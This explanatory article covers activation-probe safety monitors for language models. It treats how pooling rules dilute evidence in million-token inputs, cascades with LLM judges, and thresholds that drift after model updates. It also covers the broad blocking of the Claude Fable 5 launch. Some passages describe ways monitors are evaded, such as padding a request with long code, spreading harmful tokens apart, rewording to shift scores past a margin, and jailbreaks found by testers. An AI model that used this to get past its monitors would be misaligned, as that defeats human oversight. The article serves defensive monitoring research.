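One study found that adding a few encyclopaedia passages to a request can change a guard model's verdict. Activation probes also have trouble with added text, but the cause is easier to trace because a probe's calculation is short. A probe scores each token and then combines the scores into one number, a step called pooling. A pooling rule that works for prompts of a few hundred tokens can fail almost completely when the same request is placed inside a million tokens of code.

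Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem with their cyberattack probes, which monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a programmer can easily write a very long one by pasting in a whole codebase before asking a question.

### From hidden states to a verdict

When the monitored model reads a prompt of n tokens, it computes a hidden state xⱼ for each token j. The probe converts each hidden state into a score sⱼ, which in a linear probe is w·xⱼ. It then pools the n scores, adds the constant b, and flags the prompt if the result reaches the threshold. Three pooling rules are:

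- Mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n
- Attention: (e^(a₁)·s₁ + … + e^(aₙ)·sₙ) / (e^(a₁) + … + e^(aₙ))
- Maximum: the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

Attention pooling gives each token j a second score, aⱼ = q·xⱼ, which uses its own learned weights q and determines how much the token counts. If all the aⱼ are equal, the result is the ordinary mean. A linear probe gives the same result whether it averages the scores or scores the average hidden state, so mean pooling is the simplest probe, σ(w·x + b), applied to the average hidden state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes last-token pooling, which uses only the final token's hidden state. This can work because the model computes that hidden state from all the text before it.

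Kramár and colleagues' stronger probes pass each hidden state through a small neural network before scoring it. They also use several sets of weights, called heads, and add up the pooled results.

### Dilution and chance alarms

Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all other tokens score −0.5. The constant b is zero, and the probe flags an input if the pooled score is at least 0. In an input of 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80 × 0.5)/100 = +0.6, so the probe flags it. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 9,980 × 0.5)/10,000, or about −0.49, so the request passes. An entirely benign input would score −0.5. Lowering the threshold to catch the request would probably not help, because the means of benign texts are likely to differ by much more than 0.01.

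With these scores, the probe flags a prompt only if at least one token in eleven belongs to the harmful request. It therefore flags the 20-token request only in prompts of up to 220 tokens. The position of those 20 tokens does not affect the averaging itself, whereas the guards that Lek and colleagues tested did worse when the harmful phrase came early.

Attention pooling delays the problem. Suppose each harmful token has an attention score a that is 6 higher than the other tokens' scores, so it counts e⁶, or about 403, times as much. In the input of 10,000 tokens, the harmful tokens now get 45% of the total weight, and the pooled score is about +1.96. In an input of a million tokens, they get 0.8%, and the score is about −0.46. The probe starts to miss the request at about 81,000 tokens.

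A larger gap in attention scores would shift this limit without removing it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all attention scores lie between fixed bounds m and M, every token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows, and no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n. Training a probe only on short prompts also does little to widen the gap beyond what those prompts require.

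Adding benign tokens can never lower the maximum score, so taking the maximum doesn't dilute the evidence. But each added token is another chance for a false alarm. If each benign token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a benign input of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of raising an alarm. For 100,000 tokens, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true chance is probably lower, because real tokens aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share a context and code is repetitive, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same inputs.

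### Averages over short windows

A compromise is to average the probe's scores over each short run of neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. The evidence then has to last for several tokens, but the rest of the document can't dilute it.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues train the probe with mean pooling but use an exponential moving average when they run it. At each token, the average becomes half the new score plus half its previous value, and they take the highest value it reaches. Earlier scores quickly lose weight in this average. After a long stretch at −0.5, a single token at +5 raises it to 2.25, so one chance spike can still trigger an alarm.

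McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced a version that takes the maximum of rolling means over windows of fixed length, which they set to 40 tokens. With the scores from the example, an isolated spike gives a window average of −0.36, while 20 harmful tokens in a row give +2.25, however long the document is. The rule depends on the harmful tokens being close together. If someone spread the 20 tokens evenly over 10,000, no window would contain more than one.

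Kramár and colleagues combined this rule with attention. Their probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the maximum of these averages. They also tested MultiMax, in which each head takes its highest-scoring token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used windows during training as well in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their probe must give a verdict at every token while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one start with the same harmless paragraph, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%. To avoid this, they weight the loss at each position t in proportion to exp(zₜ/τ), where zₜ is the average score over the last 16 tokens and τ is a constant. Positions that look harmless then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the probe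 can rate the opening as harmless in both exchanges. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight. Removing either the window or the weighting let more attacks through, and removing both was worst. They cut the texts in this comparison to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't cover documents as long as those Kramár and colleagues used.

### The Gemini experiment

Kramár and colleagues deliberately kept long inputs out of training. The final training set of 3,175 prompts contained 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. They also chose thresholds using short prompts, and used long prompts only for testing.

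Each long test prompt was an ordinary coding question or a cyberattack request surrounded by code from public repositories. The long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. The attack request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

Each kind of probe was trained 100 times from different random starting points, and the version with the lowest validation loss was kept. The table gives the share of benign prompts that each filter flagged and the share of attacks that it missed. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that a language model had turned into stories.

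| Filter | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
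| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 3.94% |
| Maximum in training and in use | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 44.78% |
| Attention within windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe with long training data | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

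The errors on long inputs match what the arithmetic of pooling predicts. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. The attention probe missed seven in eight and raised no false alarms, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention pooling raises too many alarms on long inputs. The maximum rules caught almost every long attack but also flagged many benign codebases, and a version with twenty heads flagged 82.14% of them.

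The probe that uses attention within windows kept both errors low. The percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe missed seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fourteen, so the difference between the two is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues chose the window probe as their preferred one after seeing the test results, which may make it look slightly better than it is, but that can't explain the gap between 87.88% and 3.03%.

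No probe did well on every shift. The window probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the rewritten ones. The moving-average probe missed far fewer of both, but it flagged 75.41% of benign multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved deliberate evasion.

They claim that their best probe outperforms the language models they tested, but this depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. With the weights they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the preferred probe had 2.64%. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth and chose the thresholds again, the probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%.

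Adding long prompts to the training data also works, as the table shows, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The probe needs a hidden state for every token. If each hidden state has 4,096 two-byte numbers, those for a single million-token prompt take up about eight gigabytes, so the training data no longer fits in the hardware's memory. Training on long prompts did little to help with the other shifts.

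Kramár and colleagues also used a program called AlphaEvolve to search for better probes. It uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe that relies on maximum pooling and performs about as well as the window probe. But the scores that guided the search counted the probes' errors on some long inputs, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle lengths it was not developed on.

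### A pooling rule fitted to one length

On short prompts, the attention probe and the window probe performed similarly. The attention probe flagged slightly fewer benign prompts and missed slightly more attacks. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had no reason to prefer the window probe, and might well have chosen the attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks.

Training on short prompts fitted both the weights that recognise a harmful token and the rule for combining evidence across tokens. In the worked example, the probe requires one token in eleven to be harmful. That proportion is a by-product of scores and a threshold that suit short prompts, where the request makes up much of the text. In a long document, the probe may recognise the harmful tokens just as well but still pass the document because they make up too small a share of it.

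Window pooling isn't the best rule for every task either. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as conversations about medical treatment. On their test sets, mean and attention pooling did better overall than the maximum or the maximum of rolling means. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The maximum rules came close on a medical dataset, where single words may reveal more.

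The choice of pooling rule affects a probe's performance even on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* compared pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. Last-token pooling had a mean AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. But last-token pooling consistently performed poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. A developer therefore has to choose the rule for a particular task, and a rule chosen on short texts needs to be tested separately on long ones.

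### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A language model used as a monitor can make fewer errors than a probe, but it adds far more delay and expense. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (2026) measured a delay of about 480 milliseconds for each finished reply checked by an 8B version of Qwen3Guard, and noted that a second model can double the cost of serving users. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that reading out hidden states caused no measurable delay for single requests to a model with seven billion parameters, and an increase of 0.067% for batches of eight. The second paper's figures exclude the probe's own calculation.

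A cascade combines the two. The probe scores every prompt, and two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges. The system passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model, which decides. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a simpler version with one threshold, in which the larger model judges everything above it. The cost per input is then

C = C₁ + f · C₂,

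where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ that of the larger model, and f the share of harmless inputs that the probe sends on. Harmful inputs are too rare to affect the total much. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the larger model and sends on 5% of inputs, the cascade costs 5.1% as much as running the larger model on everything. This assumes that the inputs it sends on are of typical length. If a probe is mostly uncertain about very long inputs, the cost will be higher.

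Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The evidence for the lower error is weaker than that for the saving, because the error bars overlap and the researchers drew the curve by trying many thresholds on the test data. They also give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

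Other work also finds that a cascade can beat its stronger member. McKenzie and colleagues sent the prompts with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. This improved on the probe alone even when the language model was the weaker of the two. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute such gains to the two filters making different mistakes. In their cascade, a harmless prompt causes a false alarm only if both filters misjudge it.

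Anthropic has tested a cascade on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a system in which a probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a trial in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier one that ran a single large classifier on everything. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the work, reports about 1% extra computation.

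A cascade can't make up for poor pooling, though. The mean probe in the worked example gives the 10,000-token input containing the harmful request almost the same low score as harmless text, so the cascade never passes it to the language model.

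## Frozen thresholds: when the scores move and the ranking does not

A long document can pull a probe's pooled score below a threshold that worked for short prompts. Replacing the monitored model can cause a similar mismatch, because the old probe then gives the same prompt a different score. If the scores of harmful and benign prompts move together, the probe still ranks them as well as before, but its threshold flags too many or too few of them.

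### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

Suppose that the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the developer wants a false positive rate of 1%. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 with a probability of 1%, so the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. An update then adds δ to every score. The filter now flags each benign prompt whose old score was at least 2.33 − δ, so the false positive rate is

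1 − Φ(2.33 − δ),

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to 3.4%, and a shift of 1.3 raises it to 15%. The rate climbs this quickly because a normal distribution has very few values in its tail and many more slightly closer to the middle.

AUROC only compares a random harmful score H with a random benign score B, so adding δ to both leaves it unchanged for any distribution of scores. Suppose the harmful scores also have a standard deviation of 1, but a mean of 2. Then H − B has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, and AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, in every row of this table.

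| Shift in all scores | False positive rate, 1% target | Harmful prompts caught, 1% target | False positive rate, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 1% | 37% | 5% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 12.6% |
| +1.3 | 15% | 84% | 36% |

A shift in the scores multiplies the false positive rate more when the target rate is lower. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 5% rate by 2.5, although the 5% filter gains more false alarms in absolute terms.

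AUROC does change when the scores of the two classes move by different amounts. If only the benign scores rose by 0.5, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.86.

### Sixteen real updates

Shire and Kim measured how far real model updates move the operating point. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of an old model, using a pool of 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. Because the threshold depends on which benign prompts are used to set it, they repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged the results over five versions of each probe.

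They tested 16 updates of publicly available models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests. In the first phase, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows eight of the tests. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

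| Update | Phase | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old and new | AUROC, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
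| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruct stage | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second instruct stage | 2 | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The Mistral base model's update caused the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. This is about a 15-fold increase, but the table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 splits. These results are close to the made-up example with a shift of 1.3, in which AUROC is 0.92 and the share of harmful prompts caught rises from 37% to 84%.

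In all ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The update had in effect lowered the threshold. The change from Mistral instruct v0.1 to v0.2 in effect raised it, and the probe's detection rate fell by half. A deployer who watched only the number of flags might mistake that for an improvement.

The cutoff at a factor of two is somewhat arbitrary, and in four of the ten tests the ratio fell below 2 on some splits. With a target of 5% instead of 1%, the false positive rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 tests, as expected from the arithmetic above. Small neural networks used as probes have the same problem as linear probes, and their false positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase tests.

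False alarms also rose on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After an update to the Mistral base model, a probe on its sixteenth layer flagged 48.0% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5.3%.

### Why the two phases can't be compared directly

The first phase had far more failures, but several other things also changed between the phases, so the design doesn't support the conclusion that turning a base model into an instruct model does more damage than updating an instruct model.

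In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and six of the seven turned it into an instruct model. The original and updated models both read the prompt as raw text, and the probe averaged the hidden states of all tokens. In the second phase, the instruct models read the prompt inside their chat template, the fixed markers and default instructions that surround a user's message, and the probe averaged only over the message. The second phase also used one dataset instead of two, and five times as many benign prompts to set each threshold. Shire and Kim chose the second group of updates by a rule they had fixed in advance, but had no such rule for the first.

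The change in the rate depends heavily on how the probe reads the prompt. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that used only the final position of the templated prompt. The rate did not double in any of the nine tests, and it fell by more than half in three. One of those three was the Llama instruct update, which had more than doubled the rate before. These probes also used different layers and settings, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the results mean that a deployer can't easily predict even whether the rate will rise or fall.

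Two of the three second-phase failures have another possible cause besides the new weights. The Llama update added a default block of instructions to every prompt, and the first OLMo-2 update moved from raw text to a chat template. Either change would have altered the hidden states the probe receives, even if the weights had stayed the same.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the effect of the type of update. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data. More steps didn't make the damage worse. Safety data may have a larger effect because it moves even benign prompts in the direction that the probe associates with harm, which is consistent with the measured shifts.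 But the researchers trained each version only once and used only one base model.

### Estimating the new rate without new labels

A common shift isn't quite enough to explain the measured changes, because an update can also spread the scores out or squeeze them together. Shire and Kim's two-moment model includes both effects. Let m₀ and s₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and m₁ and s₁ those after it. The model replaces each old score x by

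m₁ + (x − m₀) · s₁/s₀,

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. It keeps the shape of the old distribution and changes only its position and width. In the normal example, a shift of 0.8 on its own would raise a 1% false positive rate to about 6%. If the standard deviation also grew from 1 to 1.2, the rate would be about 10%.

Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the two-moment model before they computed any second-phase results. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in the false positive rate in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a model that used only the shift. Many of those cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was that close in 77.3% and the shift-only model in 40.9%. The two-moment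 model explains a change but doesn't forecast it, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false positive rate it estimates.

A deployer can use the same idea as a check. The deployer keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the new model, and computes the mean and standard deviation of their new scores. Assuming that the scores are normal, the ratio of the new false positive rate to the old one at threshold T is

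[1 − Φ((T − m₁)/s₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − m₀)/s₀)].

The check raises an alarm if this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It needs no new labels because the deployer already knows the stored prompts are benign.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Shire and Kim compared the check with a rule from Duan (2026) that raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. They also tried a count of the stored prompts above the threshold and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between the old and new score distributions. The table covers 156 combinations of test and layer from the first phase. In about two thirds of them, the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

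| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly everything, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged many changes that were harmless at the threshold. Simple counting did about as well as the estimate. Counting relies on the roughly ten prompts in a thousand that reach the threshold, so chance affects it more, while the estimate uses all thousand prompts but assumes the scores are roughly normal.

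### Resetting the threshold

If the false positive rate has moved, the deployer can keep the same probe and set a new threshold at the score that 1% of the stored benign prompts reach under the new model. In the nine first-phase tests, this brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

A single reset is less exact than those averages. With n stored prompts and a target rate of 1%, the true rate after a reset has a standard deviation of about √(0.01 × 0.99/n), which is 0.31 percentage points for 1,000 prompts. Roughly two resets in three will therefore give a true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%. With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.1 points.

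Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After the update of the Mistral base model, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6%. On the other dataset, it caught 62.6%, down from 71.3%. For the other updates in the first phase, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

The stored prompts also have to come from the same population as the prompts that set the original threshold. Using recent traffic instead, and choosing a threshold that flags the same share of it as before, works only while the proportion of harmful prompts stays constant. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and the filter flags 40% of those and 1% of benign prompts. It then flags about 1.4% of all prompts. If the harmful share rises to 5%, harmful prompts make up most of the highest-scoring 1.4%, and a threshold that still flags only 1.4% is too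 high. When Shire and Kim simulated this label shift, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 23% on one dataset and to about 32% on the other.

Recomputing the averages that the probe uses to standardise its inputs has a related problem. The original averages come from training data that is half harmful. Averages from mostly benign traffic lie closer to the benign prompts, so subtracting them makes every prompt score as more harmful. In the first-phase tests, this left the false positive rate at about 5 to 24 times its target.

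### Artificial noise in the embeddings

In the ICLR workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking itself collapsed, a much more pessimistic result. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings (the final token's hidden state, scaled to length 1). They then imitated a model update, without replacing the model, by adding random noise to the test embeddings and scaling them back to length 1.

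Noise with a magnitude of about 0.02 reduced AUROC from 85% to about 50%, which is chance. But the classifier's mean confidence, the probability it assigned to its own verdicts, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Average confidence is a poor warning sign because noise can push a score from +3 to −3, which reverses the verdict but leaves the confidence at 95%.

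The formula Sahoo and colleagues give for their Gaussian noise turns a vector of length 1 by about 31°, though they describe the turn as about 1°. The formula adds an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the total change has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Their figure would be correct if the whole change had length 0.02. A typical coordinate of a vector of length 1 is about 1/√896, or 0.033, so the noise added to it is typically more than half as large as the coordinate itself.

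In another version, Sahoo and colleagues added the same vector to every embedding. A vector of length 0.02 turns the embeddings by about 1°, but it moves every score by nearly the same amount, so AUROC should hardly change. Yet they report that AUROC ended near chance in all versions at the largest magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for this version.

Real updates can cause large rotations without destroying the ranking. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruct model and a distilled model (one fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

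The two studies report similar angles, but the angles measure different things. Gaussian noise moves each text in its own random direction, which scrambles the order of the scores. An update applies the same new function to every text, and much of the resulting change is common to harmful and benign prompts. If the direction that separates the classes turns by θ, a probe fixed to the old direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation, or 82% at 35°. In the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than this simple calculation predicts.

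Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may change embeddings differently from the noise they used, so studies of real updates are better evidence about practice. Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reused, but this applies only to how they rank prompts. Shire and Kim point out that at the default threshold, which nobody had set for a particular error rate, the same probes flagged more harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models.

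### When the ranking suffers too

Some real updates do damage the ranking. Duan froze probes for four tasks on two instruct models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, changed the median AUROC by less than 0.01. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, lowered it by a median of 0.037, and LoRA on a quantised model lowered it by 0.057. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA cases and 54% of those that also involved quantisation.

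The task made a large difference. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a drop of that size in 57% of cases, but probes that separated safe from unsafe XSTest prompts had one in only 8%. Testing only on XSTest would have made frozen probes look quite reliable.

In Shire and Kim's own LoRA experiments, AUROC fell by a median of only about 0.009, and they can't explain why this differs from Duan's result. The two studies used different models, data and tasks. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because Duan tested six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's figure comes from the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers in their first-phase tests, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106.

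Resetting the threshold can't restore a lost ranking, but the updated model usually still contains the information needed to restore it. Duan found that probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Duan also tested a less demanding repair, which uses unlabelled prompts to translate the new hidden states back into the old model's coordinates. Judged by AUROC, it fixed all 111 damaged cases tested. When Shire and Kim applied this repair to their own updates, one way of fitting the translation left the false positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. A deployer who uses this repair still has to check the threshold afterwards.

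In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on each text's relation to a set of reference texts. These probes kept more of their performance after model updates than standard probes did, but they occasionally failed when transferred to a different model.

The same two kinds of failure occur when the inputs change but the model doesn't. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning reduced F1 at a frozen threshold more than it reduced AUROC. Stronger changes to the surface of the text could destroy the ranking as well.

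### What to re-measure after an update

Shire and Kim recommend that deployers re-measure the false positive rate after every update by running stored benign prompts through the new model, with the same chat template and default instructions as in deployment. The test should use the deployed threshold, even if it was deliberately set low as a precaution, because a result at a 5% target rate may not hold at 1%.

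Testing on ordinary benign prompts can miss a rise in false alarms. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false positive rate rose by a factor of 1.17 on general benign prompts but 2.18 on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. A separate test on prompts of this kind would expose such a change.

Deployers also need labelled harmful prompts to measure the detection rate at the threshold. With both harmful and benign prompts, they can compute the AUROC on the new model, which helps them choose a repair. If AUROC has held up and only the false positive rate has moved, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC has fallen substantially, the probe probably needs retraining or realignment.

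After resetting the threshold, the deployer should measure the false positive rate on benign prompts that were not used to set it. The rate on the prompts that were used will be about 1% regardless of how well the new threshold works on others.

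## Wide safety margins and what they cost

If a deployer can't predict how far a filter's scores will shift, the simplest precaution is to set the threshold low, so that the filter still blocks harmful requests that score somewhat lower than expected. The filter will also block more benign requests, and because nearly all requests are benign, even a small increase in the false positive rate affects many people.

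### Base rates

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 benign ones. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about 100,000 benign requests and catches at most 100 harmful ones, so no more than one flag in a thousand is correct. If π is the harmful share of requests, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, the share of flags that are correct is

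π(1 − FNR) / (π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π) · FPR).

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be about as low as π, here 0.001%. Even at the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's December 2025 trial, a filter would flag 5,000 of the 10 million requests, at least 4,900 of them wrongly.

As the margin widens, catching each further harmful request also means blocking more benign requests than the one before. The table uses the made-up scores from the discussion of frozen thresholds, where the mean scores of harmful and benign requests are 2 standard deviations apart.

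| False positive rate | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Extra benign requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 37 | 2,700 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 64 | 15,000 |
| 36% | 3.6 million | 95 | 100,000 |

Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a request with a given score is harmful, L the harm from letting a harmful request through, and c the harm from blocking a benign one. Blocking does less harm on average if p/(1 − p) exceeds c/L. If missing an attack is as bad as wrongly blocking a million requests, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, even though almost all the requests it blocks will be benign.

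A developer can also reduce c, for example by having a weaker model answer blocked requests. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 with very broad blocking.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra classifiers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI.

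The cybersecurity filter is a cascade of a probe and a language model, modelled on the one in the December 2025 trial. If the filter flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice. Programs that use Anthropic's API get an error by default, but their developers can turn on the same fallback.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin as a set of requests that the company knows are probably benign but blocks anyway. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the extreme case of biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all queries blocked, rather than delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Harmful and beneficial biology can be hard to tell apart.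 For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

The margin is also meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks. Suppose the threshold is 1, a borderline request scores 1.5, and a seriously harmful one scores 4. A rewording that lowers both scores by 2 gets the borderline request through, but the filter still blocks the harmful one, which now scores 2. With a threshold of 3, the same rewording would let the harmful request through.

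A safety margin fails if a rewording moves the score by more than the margin. Pinneri and Louizos found two refusals that a guard model scored at nearly opposite ends of its scale, a gap wider than any usable margin.

In Anthropic's own tests, the launch safeguards were hard to get past. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. On a benchmark of software exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours, but had not reliably extended it to long tasks by launch. None of these results isolates the effect of the wide margin, because Fable 5's classifiers also had new training data.

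### False alarms in use

Complaints about Fable 5 began almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although Fable 5 answered it normally when the article was published soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

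Such reports show which kinds of benign requests the filter blocked, but not how often it blocked them. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* contrasts Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback with the experiences of users such as the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said that standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards. The two are compatible, because if one session in 25 involved biology and the filter flagged all of those, only 4% of sessions would have a fallback, but a biologist would have one in every session.

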